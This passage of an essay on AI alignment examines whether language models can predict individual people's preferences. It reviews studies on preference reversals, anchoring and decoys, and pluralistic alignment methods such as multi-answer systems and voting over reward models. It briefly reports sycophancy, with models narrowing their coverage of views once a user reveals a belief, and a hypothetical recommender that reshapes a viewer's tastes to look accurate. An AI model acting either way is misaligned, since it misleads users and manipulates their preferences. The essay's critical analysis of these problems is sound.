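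There are also reasons to be cautious about both studies. Park and two of his co-authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data first. The Columbia researchers published their data, but they used one panel and mainly one type of twin. Much stronger language models have appeared since.

### The same person on another topic

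The same person can want different things in different situations, like the nurse who wants percentages at work but not at home. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle a change of situation or topic. The study collected interviews and questionnaires from 54 people about health care, surveillance cameras and rules on what may be built in a neighbourhood. A model then had to predict how a person's opinion would respond to new circumstances, such as how they would rate surveillance cameras if the operators kept the footage for only two days. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points of the person's answer on a ten-point scale.

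The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted people's answers correctly 68.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 58.2% of the time, and people who answered again after two weeks matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time. The model closed less than two fifths of the gap between those two figures, compared with two thirds on the GSS. The retest figure is rough because it comes from only 13 people.

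Li and colleagues also changed what GPT-4o knew about the person.

| What GPT-4o knew | Accuracy on new circumstances |
|---|---|
| The person's interview on the same topic | 63.1% |
| The person's interview on another topic | 44.6% |
| Demographics only | 39.8% |
| Someone else's interview on the same topic | 39.3% |

Random guessing scored 43.1%. Giving GPT-4o someone else's interview didn't help, so it must have been using information about the individual. Most studies of personalised reward models lack this check. But replacing the person's interview with one on another topic removed about four fifths of the improvement that the interview gave over demographics.

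Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic and do not learn how a person reasons. Another explanation is that someone's opinions about cameras contain little information about their opinions on building rules, so no model could predict one from the other very well. Asking people to make the same predictions from the same interviews would help distinguish these explanations. If they did much better than GPT-4o, that would show that the interviews contained the information.

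Longer interviews did not improve predictions about new circumstances either. Increasing the number of interview answers from five to the full set changed accuracy by no more than one point. Many of the errors came from wrongly predicting that an opinion would stay the same. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change only 49% of the time, but it correctly predicted the direction of change 89% of the time.

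### A model of behaviour in 160 experiments

In 2025, Marcel Binz and co-authors published Centaur, a single model intended to predict people's choices in many different tasks. They built it by training the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments on decision-making, memory, learning and other subjects. Given a description of the experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It is therefore a person-conditioned model, though for most people its only information about them is what they did in the last few minutes.

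According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), Binz and co-authors consider building a "computational model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain" a key step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that Centaur predicted new participants better than models designed for particular experiments and also generalised to some new tasks.

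Orr and colleagues object that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. A theory of human memory should rule out some kinds of behaviour, such as remembering an event better as time passes, but Centaur could learn that pattern just as easily if it appeared in the training data. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that two systems can produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms, as birds and aeroplanes do when they fly. They found that in one widely used learning experiment, language models with no training on the task came close to Centaur's fit when given a description of the task.

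These objections seem right about theories of cognition, but a model can predict choices without explaining them. The lack of a mechanism matters for prediction when circumstances change, because a model that only fits past behaviour may have no basis for predicting what people will do in an unfamiliar experiment, while one that represents how they make decisions has some.

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet tested how well such models handle new people and new experiments. They trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 and measured the probability each assigned to the choices people made. The table shows their main results, converted to a typical probability per choice, for eight models they trained in the same way.

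| Models | New people, familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best model without training on Psych-101 | 52% | 42% |
| Eight models trained on Psych-101 | 58–60% | 36–45% |

The columns cover different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Training on human choices made all the models better at predicting new people in familiar experiments. With enough adjustable weights, a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched the researchers' copy of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger. In new experiments, larger models did clearly better than smaller ones, but only three of the 14 trained models beat the best untrained one.

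Earlier critics suggested that Centaur mostly continues patterns in a participant's past choices and ignores the experiment. Oh and Gobet tested this on their own models by replacing the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. The models lost about three quarters of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance. They were therefore using the content of the experiments, though what they learned from it often failed to carry over to new experiments.

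Centaur also did not help in the new studies at Columbia, where it performed worse than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for their twins. They suggest that the older Llama model Centaur is built on, or the way they formatted the questions, may be partly responsible.

### New people and new contexts

A model can predict new people fairly well if they come from a similar population and face a familiar kind of question. Opus 5.5 reached 72.8% on the GSS without training on other participants' answers. Its accuracy differed by less than three points between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education and income. Those gaps were no larger than the differences in how consistently the groups answered. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Both samples were American, so neither study is good evidence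 about people in other countries, and fewer than 3% of Park and colleagues' participants had not finished high school.

Predictions for new contexts are much less reliable, and more information of the same kind does little to improve them. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, or 96 minutes, accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A longer interview of the same kind would probably not have improved predictions for the economic games much either.

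Developers could instead ask other people the new question and learn how their answers relate to existing data about them. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each GSS answer from a person's other survey answers and demographics. Trained on 25 other people's answers, it was right 57.6% of the time, worse than always guessing the most common answer. With 200, it reached 69.8%, about the same as Opus 5.5 with the interview. This approach works only if the existing data contain the relevant information, which they apparently did not for the games. It also requires new data for each new kind of question, whereas a universal model would have to predict answers to questions nobody has asked before.

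Poor predictions in new contexts do not prove that a universal model is impossible. Park and colleagues suggest combining what people say about themselves with records of what they do, such as how they use their computers. These records might help predict choices that interviews don't, but they too would come from particular situations. A developer trying to find out whether the nurse wants percentages on the ward would probably learn more by asking her a few questions about her work than by interviewing her for another two hours about her life.

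## Whether a person has stable preferences to model

Asking the nurse whether she wants percentages on the ward reveals her preference only if she had one before the question. If she works out an answer on the spot, the wording of the question may influence it. Random inconsistency in people's answers limits how accurately a model can predict them. If the inconsistency is systematic, a model can learn to predict it perfectly and still have no single ranking to report.

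### Answers that depend on the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people could be made to contradict themselves predictably by having them choose between bets and then price them. The bets came in pairs with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. First, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

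The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but put a higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Students who had chosen the safe bet later asked more for the long shot in 83% of cases. Indifference doesn't seem to explain this, because on a scale from 1 to 4 the students rated the strength of their preference for the safe bet at 3.1 on average, whether or not their prices later contradicted it. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for real winnings after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. The reversal rate was still 56%. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

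Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with one student. He had chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times. But his final selling prices were 400 points for the first bet and 550 for the second. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said yes.

No single reward function fits these answers. His choices imply that the safe bet has the higher reward, but he priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, which implies the reverse if he prefers more points to fewer. If he would also buy at those prices, a dealer could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. He could avoid this loss by refusing to trade with the dealer again.

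Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, whereas a choice has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, students were more likely to put the higher price on the long shot when its prize was much larger than the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize did not affect their choices. The possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

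A model that takes the form of the question as an input could therefore predict both answers by giving prizes more weight in pricing and losses more weight in choosing, but it would have two rewards for each bet. More data about prices and choices would make both rewards more precise without showing which one an assistant should use when it buys bets for the student. A third kind of question wouldn't settle the matter either. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mostly on the probabilities, as their choices do, but the two methods could agree because they share a bias.

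### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

The social security experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann used as an example of a bias comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

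The fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the highest numbers offered $56. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. An assistant could use their answers to choose between the two products. But if the keyboard cost $30, the assistant would buy it for a typical student in the highest group and not for one in the lowest, because of a number that has nothing to do with keyboards. (Armstrong and Mindermann's remark that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine rests on correlations of 0.42 and 0.33, which are too close to tell apart with 55 students.)

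Ignorance of the product cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 132 people at MIT listened to an unpleasant 30-second sound and then said how much they would have to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. Before naming a price, some were asked whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine trials, the first group asked for an average of 40 cents and the second for 60 cents, though both groups knew what the sound was like.

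Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers her earlier choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary. A reward model could therefore fit her answers very well and still reflect the first price she happened to see. High agreement on a retest two weeks later would not rule this out, because she might remember that price or her answer to it.

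The size of the effect is disputed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect, but also evidence of smaller or no effects when the number is random or participants have incentives to answer carefully. The experiment with the six products used both a random number and incentives. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, repeated a study that had reported a 31% increase in bids. Their version had a much better chance of detecting a real effect, and it found an increase of 3.4%, with a margin of error that included zero. But not every reported failure to replicate is convincing. Maniadis, Tufano and List said they could not reproduce one of Ariely and colleagues' results, and Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new data agreed with the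 original. Random numbers probably do not usually triple what people will pay, so preference reversals are better evidence that people construct some of their preferences when asked.

### Choices that depend on the menu

When developers train a reward model on pairs of answers and use it to choose among many, they assume that adding a third answer doesn't change how a person compares the other two. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tested a similar assumption on 153 business students, who chose between products described by two numbers. For example, one beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, which made it clearly worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second.

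Students chose decoys only 2% of the time, but adding a decoy raised the share of students who chose the product it resembled. The increase averaged about nine percentage points across six kinds of product. For one car, the share rose from 44% to 66%.

No fixed reward for each car can produce this result, even with noise. Suppose the rewards vary from person to person and from moment to moment in any way that doesn't depend on the menu. Whenever the car has the highest reward of the three options, it also has a higher reward than its original competitor, so adding the decoy can never increase its share.

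A reward that takes the menu as an input can easily produce the effect. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a share of 44% corresponds to a reward 0.24 below the competitor's, and a share of 66% to a reward 0.66 above it. If we ignore the few people who choose the decoy, adding 0.9 to the reward of any option that clearly beats another on the menu reproduces this change. But the model must limit how the menu can affect rewards. Ten possible answers make 1,013 menus of two or more, and if each menu could have its own unrelated rewards, choices from one menu would not help predict choices from another.

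The effect on individuals was smaller than the differences between groups suggest. Huber and colleagues asked 93 of the students to choose again two weeks later without the decoys. In 69 cases, a student had chosen the favoured product only when the decoy was present, and in 40 cases only when it was absent. Ordinary inconsistency would produce about as many changes in each direction, so it probably explains most of them. Later experiments typically found no effect when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. Decoys may therefore matter less for chatbot answers, which people can read for themselves, than for products described only by numbers.

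Some people have good reasons to care about which other options are available. Huber and colleagues mention a woman in a small town who likes a hat less if the shop has a second one, because a neighbour might buy it, and a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Both have stable preferences once we describe the options fully, as "the only such hat in town" or "the most expensive dish here". Describing the car buyer's options this fully would make his preferences stable too, but he might be embarrassed to learn that a car he would never buy had changed his mind. An assistant cannot tell from his choices alone whether to treat the decoy's influence as a reason or a mistake, so it needs a normative assumption to decide.

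### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A reward function implies that one of two options is better or that they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues in a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, that options can also be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. In one of her examples, a drinker may find that neither of two very different teas tastes better, and still find this after one of them is slightly improved. If the teas had been equally good, the improved one would now taste better.

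Chang doesn't think this is ignorance, since the drinker knows how both teas taste to her. She also rejects the explanation that words like "better" are vague. We can settle whether a strange vehicle counts as a bus by arbitrarily choosing a more precise definition, but that would be a terrible way to decide whether a child should go into foster care.

Suppose a cancer patient must choose between surgery, which offers a longer life, and drugs, which offer a more comfortable one. She considers them on a par. The hospital then offers her surgery with a nicer room. She prefers this to surgery with the ordinary room, but still considers it on a par with the drugs. No reward function can represent all three judgments as they stand. The nicer room must raise the reward for surgery, so the reward for drugs cannot equal the reward for surgery both with and without it. An assistant that used a complete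 ranking could recommend surgery because of the room.

A model that allows for noise in a patient's choices can still misrepresent her preferences. If she would choose surgery with a nicer room over the same surgery with an ordinary room 99 times in 100, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the difference in reward at 4.6. If she would also choose surgery with the ordinary room over drugs half the time, the formula predicts that she would choose surgery with the nicer room over drugs 99% of the time, but she might still choose it only about half the time. A model that took the similarity of the two surgery options into account could get all three probabilities right, but a prediction of 50% would not show whether she was indifferent, torn or careless.

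A developer could instead keep several reward functions for her, such as one that emphasises survival and one that emphasises comfort, and call one option better than another only if every function scores it higher. The functions would all favour the same option for the room, but they would rank surgery and drugs differently. This method doesn't produce a complete ranking, but it preserves her actual judgments.

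Chang wants machines to pass hard choices like this to people. In her example, a hiring program rates two candidates as on a par, because Arun is more productive and Bing is more creative and works better in a team. If the hiring committee commits to productivity, the program makes the smallest change to its criteria that puts Arun ahead, and applies the new criteria to later candidates. If the committee picks Arun without making that commitment, the program records the choice and keeps treating the two as a hard case.

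In Chang's view, the commitment creates a new reason to prefer Arun, so even a perfect prediction of the commitment could not replace it. She supports this with a case in which the committee falsely reports a commitment and the program then misjudges later candidates. The case shows that a false record does harm, but not that an accurate prediction would. Still, if she is right about commitment, a model could predict every choice a careful person makes without finding an existing preference behind the hard ones, because the person had none until they chose.

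### Preferences that change

A person's preferences can also change after a model has learned them. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, the writer Magnus Vinding reports that a modest number of new arguments changed him from a classical utilitarian into a negative utilitarian, someone who gives priority to reducing suffering. A model might have predicted this if its input had included his recent reading. In principle, including it only makes the input larger, though the model would have to predict how he responds to arguments that are new to him.

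It is harder to say what a model should do when it causes the change. Suppose a viewer chooses documentaries over thrillers 60% of the time, so a film service that always predicts a documentary is 60% accurate. If a month of thriller recommendations leads her to choose thrillers 95% of the time, the service can reach 95% accuracy by always predicting a thriller. It would have become more accurate by making her more predictable, which Russell criticizes social media algorithms for doing.

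On the Bradley–Terry scale, a thriller is worth 0.4 less to her than a documentary under her original preferences and 2.9 more under her new ones. A model that took its own recommendations as inputs could predict both stages correctly, but somebody would still have to decide which preferences should count. Always using her current preferences would reward the service for changing her, while always using her original ones would prevent her from developing a taste for anything new.

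Her own view of the change might help. She never asked anyone to make her like thrillers, whereas a patient afraid of percentages might ask an assistant for help getting used to them. But an assistant that relies on such views has an incentive to influence them.

Asking people about their preferences may change them. Ariely and colleagues think that people's valuations are often easy to change until they make a first decision, which then serves as a precedent for later ones. In the experiment with the unpleasant sound, a single hypothetical question changed the payments people asked for by about half. A program that interviews new users to learn their preferences could be shaping those preferences with its first question. Developers could check by choosing the first question at random and seeing whether later answers depend on it.

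### Letting the person decide

One remedy for contradictory choices is to point out the contradiction and treat what the person says after thinking about it as their preference. The evidence on how well this works comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, people make two choices.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
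| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second. If getting nothing has a reward of 0 and people maximise their expected reward, taking A in the first choice means that 0.11 × r($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × r($5 million), and taking B in the second means the opposite. This combination violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a part that both options share should not affect which option is better. Both options include the same 89% chance of $1 million in the first choice, and the same 89% chance of nothing in the second.

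This puzzle divided Slovic and Tversky's subjects. Some changed their minds after reading arguments against their choices, but violating the principle remained the most common pattern. The study was small and used imaginary money. *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* describes a repetition with 147 people whose choices had real consequences, and arguments for the principle did not eliminate the violations there either.

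Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage broke his own principle when he first met the puzzle, then persuaded himself that he had made an error. An assistant that corrected these choices in everyone would have helped Savage but overruled many people who had heard his argument and rejected it. Those people need not be confused, since they might think getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain million than in an ordinary gamble. If we treat these as different outcomes, a reward function can fit both choices.

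A person-conditioned model could in principle learn which people agree with Savage. But if arguments can change a person's mind, what they prefer on reflection may depend on which arguments they hear and in what order. Whoever picks the arguments then has some influence over what counts as the person's preference.

### Cleaning choices of error

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as the result of errors and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without the errors, rather than waiting for people to correct themselves. This looks fairly easy for the unpleasant sound. People who had not heard a price asked for 44 cents on average, so an economist could subtract 16 cents from the answers of those who had first considered 50 cents. For the bets, there is no error-free answer to use as a baseline, because students had to either choose or set a price. For the decoys,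 the two-option menu could serve as a baseline, but it isn't obvious why people's preferences should be more genuine when they have fewer options.

In 2016, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this programme treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no good reason to believe this inner agent exists. Removing someone's errors of memory, attention or self-control might not leave a consistent preference ranking.

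A woman in a cafeteria might take whichever of cake and fruit she sees first. She might know all the relevant facts, reason perfectly and find both easy to resist, but simply want whatever is in front of her. If so, neither choice is a mistake, and the economist has no error to remove. The only evidence of an error is her inconsistency, and calling that an error assumes that she has a consistent preference.

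The objection still allows us to correct errors that we can identify in some other way. If a patient chooses a treatment because she misread a 5% risk as 50%, an assistant should tell her. Such corrections are useful, but they will not turn everybody's choices into a complete ranking.

### Building a ranking from partial preferences

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong explains his proposal for constructing a reward function for a person who does not already have one. Since behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, he looks for them in the small mental models people use when they judge one outcome better than another. Someone going to the cinema might picture herself at the film with and without a friend, and prefer going with the friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because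 the model leaves out nearly everything else in the world. A machine would identify many partial preferences and then combine them into one reward function.

Suppose the dieter pictures himself on the sofa in the evening and rates having cake 3 points better than not having it. In the morning he pictures the bathroom scales and rates having skipped cake 2 points better than having eaten it. By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world, which favours cake by 1 point. But the dieter also has a preference about his preferences: he wants his cravings to count for only half. The total is then 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the assistant should keep cake out of the house.

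Armstrong lets preferences about preferences override the defaults, while ensuring that the process always produces an answer. He uses a different rule to combine preferences about a person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true. This rule tries not to sacrifice too much of any of them. He does not simply revise everything until it is consistent, because some very consistent sets of preferences are too simple, such as those of someone who cares about nothing. Armstrong still wants the result to be a reward function, partly because people without one can lose things they value for no benefit, as the student with the two bets could, and partly because he wants a target that will not keep changing.

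The default rules are themselves normative assumptions. Adding the dieter's preferences together requires a common scale for his morning and evening judgments, and a rule that took the more frequent or the calmer judgment could give a different answer. His own views about how to combine them may not be a reliable guide. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that people often answer such questions in ways that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. It also compares the programme with early attempts at image recognition, in which researchers designed features by hand. Large networks that learned their own features eventually did much better.

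That comparison is less helpful here than it seems. Image recognition researchers could check a network's answers against labels that people mostly agreed on, but nobody has a list of correctly combined preferences. In the discussion below the comments, their author accepts that humans must work hard to supply the information a machine needs to distinguish human values from everything else it could learn about people. Another participant suggests that the machine could find cases where plausible interpretations of a person's answers disagree, and ask about those. This would help when the person has an answer. The author replies that people can be unreliable about unfamiliar situations and may contradict themselves when a machine asks about them.

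Armstrong agrees that the gaps are the hardest part. He calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and "underdefined", and says the first three are relatively easy to handle. He imagines an elected leader who begins to act like a dictator. A person has one model about resisting tyranny and another about accepting election results, and both apply to the new situation. The person may have no preference about it yet, so any rule for combining the models would add something new.

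### How much one person's preferences can determine

Vinding thinks these gaps make precise alignment with even one person impossible in principle. A brain holds far too little information to represent everything that matters in the world, let alone rank all its possible futures. He compares asking what we would want in the distant future with asking what our ancestors ten million years ago would have wanted us to do about space colonisation. He concludes that we can give a machine at most a set of rough rules.

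The limit on information rules out storing a ranking as a list, because a world with only 300 independent yes-or-no features has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. A person can instead rank states with a short rule. For example, "the fewer people in pain, the better" ranks every one of those states, apart from ties. Similarly, a few weights on shared features can rank answers that nobody has written yet.

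Vinding argues more convincingly that people don't stick to such rules when they meet new cases. Small changes in what someone knows can reverse her opinion about a moral dilemma, so even a nearly perfect model of her present brain would give only a guess about what she would say later. Improving the model would not fully solve this, because her future opinion also depends on experiences she has not had. A model could predict what she would think after each of several possible lives, but her present preferences might not determine which of those opinions should count.

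Whether a person has stable preferences matters much more for some uses of a preference model than for others. A patient's preferences may be definite enough to determine whether she should hear a percentage today, even if they don't cover most of the distant future. Russell defines preferences as rankings of gambles over complete futures, which requires much more. No amount of data about her could fill in such a ranking if she has never formed the preferences it requires. Armstrong takes this as a reason not to move too far into situations where people's moral categories stop working, though he thinks a hugely transformed future could still stay within that limit.

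## Pluralist alternatives to a universal model

If a patient considers surgery and drugs on a par, a preference model has no preference to predict, but an assistant that explains the case for each could still help her. Explaining the case for each option is one form of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people who disagree without reducing their views to one ranking. Some pluralist methods need no information about individuals, but others need a person-conditioned model.

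### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define Overton, distributional and steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current rules.

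An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer, so it would describe all three positions. (The Overton window is the range of opinions the public considers acceptable.) Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer can use a survey to learn which positions people hold, without knowing anything about the person asking. But someone has to decide how much support makes an answer reasonable, and if the threshold is too low, the model will present fringe claims as one side of a balanced debate. This approach also fails when hearing one of the answers is itself the problem, because an assistant can't both give a cancer patient the percentage and withhold it.

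A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does, so it would recommend a broad expansion in half of its conversations. The developer needs only the share of residents who hold each view, which an anonymous poll provides. Such a model is useful for simulating a survey but bad at serving a particular resident. If it answered at random in these proportions, it would match a randomly chosen resident's view 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), compared with 50% for a model that always gave the most popular answer.

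A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies, such as one that gives priority to people with limited mobility. How much data about individuals it needs depends on the perspective. Books may be enough to represent a school of philosophy. To represent a demographic group, the developer needs data about its members, and the model will combine the views of members who disagree. To represent one particular resident, the model must use data about her to predict what she would say, which makes it a person-conditioned model.

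*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. This is a good reason to test for each separately, but it doesn't make steering a model to an individual any easier.

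### How pluralistic current models are

Current models leave out most of the views people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 participants representative of the US population. Participants rated how well the models' answers represented their own view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues then grouped the participants by opinion and calculated the share of groups whose view an answer represented well. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented.

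*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits what people wrote in real discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Models covered a narrower range of these claims when the user had revealed a belief, which the paper attributes to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A system that adapts to its user may therefore become less pluralistic in the Overton sense.

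Developers can bring a model's answers closer to a population's without training it on survey results. In *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), a language model writes perspectives for invented personas, and a second model uses those perspectives to estimate how opinion divides. In tests with four models on two sets of questions, the gap between the estimated and real distributions, by a standard measure, was 8.4% to 26.4% smaller than with an earlier method, Modular Pluralism.

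Even a model that perfectly matches a population's overall preferences can make large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures gets the overall share right, at 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, measured both kinds of accuracy on real people. They gave three models six facts about each of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, including age, education and party, and asked how each person had answered two questions about vaccines. In the survey, 43% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. In the models' predictions, that share was 5%, 14% and 28%.

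Rewriting the prompt in the style of a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals on this question, but it made the overall distribution of predictions less accurate and slightly increased the average squared error. The agreement score improved only because the spread and average of the predictions changed, so this is not a clear case of better individual predictions producing a less accurate distribution. It does show that developers who want accuracy at both the individual and population levels need to test for each.

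### Letting the user choose from several answers

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose a system that gives k answers to each question and lets the user pick one. They compare it with rival models that give a single answer and don't know who is asking. The system is robustly aligned at level f(k) if, for every question and every such rival,

P(a random user likes one of the k answers at least as much as the rival's) ≥ f(k)

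Cai and Zheng call a family of such systems universally aligned if f(k) approaches 1 as k grows. They prove that a single model can achieve f(k) = k/(k + 1) by drawing k independent answers, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guarantee is 50% with one answer, about 83% with five and 99% with 99.

The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit an answer and a random user picks the best. The game has an equilibrium in which all the players choose their answers at random with the same probabilities, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and no player could win more often by doing something else. If the system supplies k of the answers this way and the rival supplies the last, the rival wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time whatever it submits, so the system succeeds at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

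Offering a user several answers to choose from works only if the answers vary. If a model always gives cancer patients the percentage because 69% of them want it, five answers will all contain the percentage, and the other 31% of patients will have none they like. If the model instead gave each kind of answer half the time, only one in 32 sets of five would lack the kind a patient wanted. Cai and Zheng prove that this problem affects Nash learning from human feedback, a training method designed to produce a model that wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival. In some populations, drawing more answers from the resulting model never raises the share it is guaranteed to win noticeably above half.

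The guarantee is weaker than the word "universal" suggests. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers and each is the favourite of one user in 1,000. A system that offers five answers will include a given user's favourite at most 0.5% of the time. It can still meet the 83% condition, because the competing systems offer only one answer and also have no information about the user. A person-conditioned model that could give each user their favourite would almost always do better.

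Cai and Zheng assume that users pick the answer they like best, and that how much they like an answer does not depend on what else is on the list. The experiments with decoys cast some doubt on the second assumption. Cai and Zheng also acknowledge that users may not want to read many answers. If a user reads only two answers from a system designed to give five, the guarantee falls to 2/6, which is worse than the 1/2 from a system designed to give one. They suggest that a second model could choose for the user, based on the user's characteristics and past interactions. But that would be a person-conditioned model, and its mistakes would weaken the guarantee.

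Reading the rejected answers can also do harm. A patient who does not want to know her chance of dying will already have seen it by the time she picks a gentler answer. If a dieter picks cake from a list of five desserts, the system still has not learned whether he wants help to stop eating it. Cai and Zheng present only mathematical results and leave experiments with language models to future work.

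### Voting with learned rewards

Some decisions apply to everyone, such as whether to remove a post from an online forum, so users cannot each pick their own answer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes letting reward models of individual people vote. The system first learns shared features and a few weights for each person. For each decision, a language model suggests several options, a jury of the personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, developers recruit new people and fit only their weights.

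Voting doesn't require jurors' rewards to share a common unit, as averaging does. Multiplying all of a juror's weights by ten makes their rewards ten times as large but leaves their ranking the same, so jurors with extreme rewards have no extra influence. Developers can also inspect how each juror voted and change the jury or the rule, neither of which is possible with a single pooled reward. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes. Adding a near copy of an option does not change the outcome under this rule, which is useful because language models often write several versions of the same answer.

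Voting has the disadvantage of ignoring how strongly people feel. In the 70/30 population, A would win the vote, just as it won with the pooled reward, even though B has the higher average reward.

Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She wrote typical moral weights for each century by hand, on six dimensions including care, authority and purity. The learned reward models ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs correctly. This was an easy test, because the program already had the six dimensions and the simulated people's rewards were exact weighted sums of them.

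The choice of voting rule mattered most when the jury was diverse. Freedman drew juries of 30 equally from the three centuries and had them vote on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. On gender equality and marriage, instant runoff and plurality voting (where the option with the most first choices wins) usually picked the answer that a purely 16th-century jury preferred. Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts how many other options each option beats by a majority, usually picked the 20th-century jury's answer. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with each other much more than jurors from the other centuries did, so many of them ranked the same answer first. All four rules agreed only on witchcraft. The experiment used just three questions and invented voters, so it can't show how often the choice of rule would matter in practice.

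No voting rule avoids all such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet three modest conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

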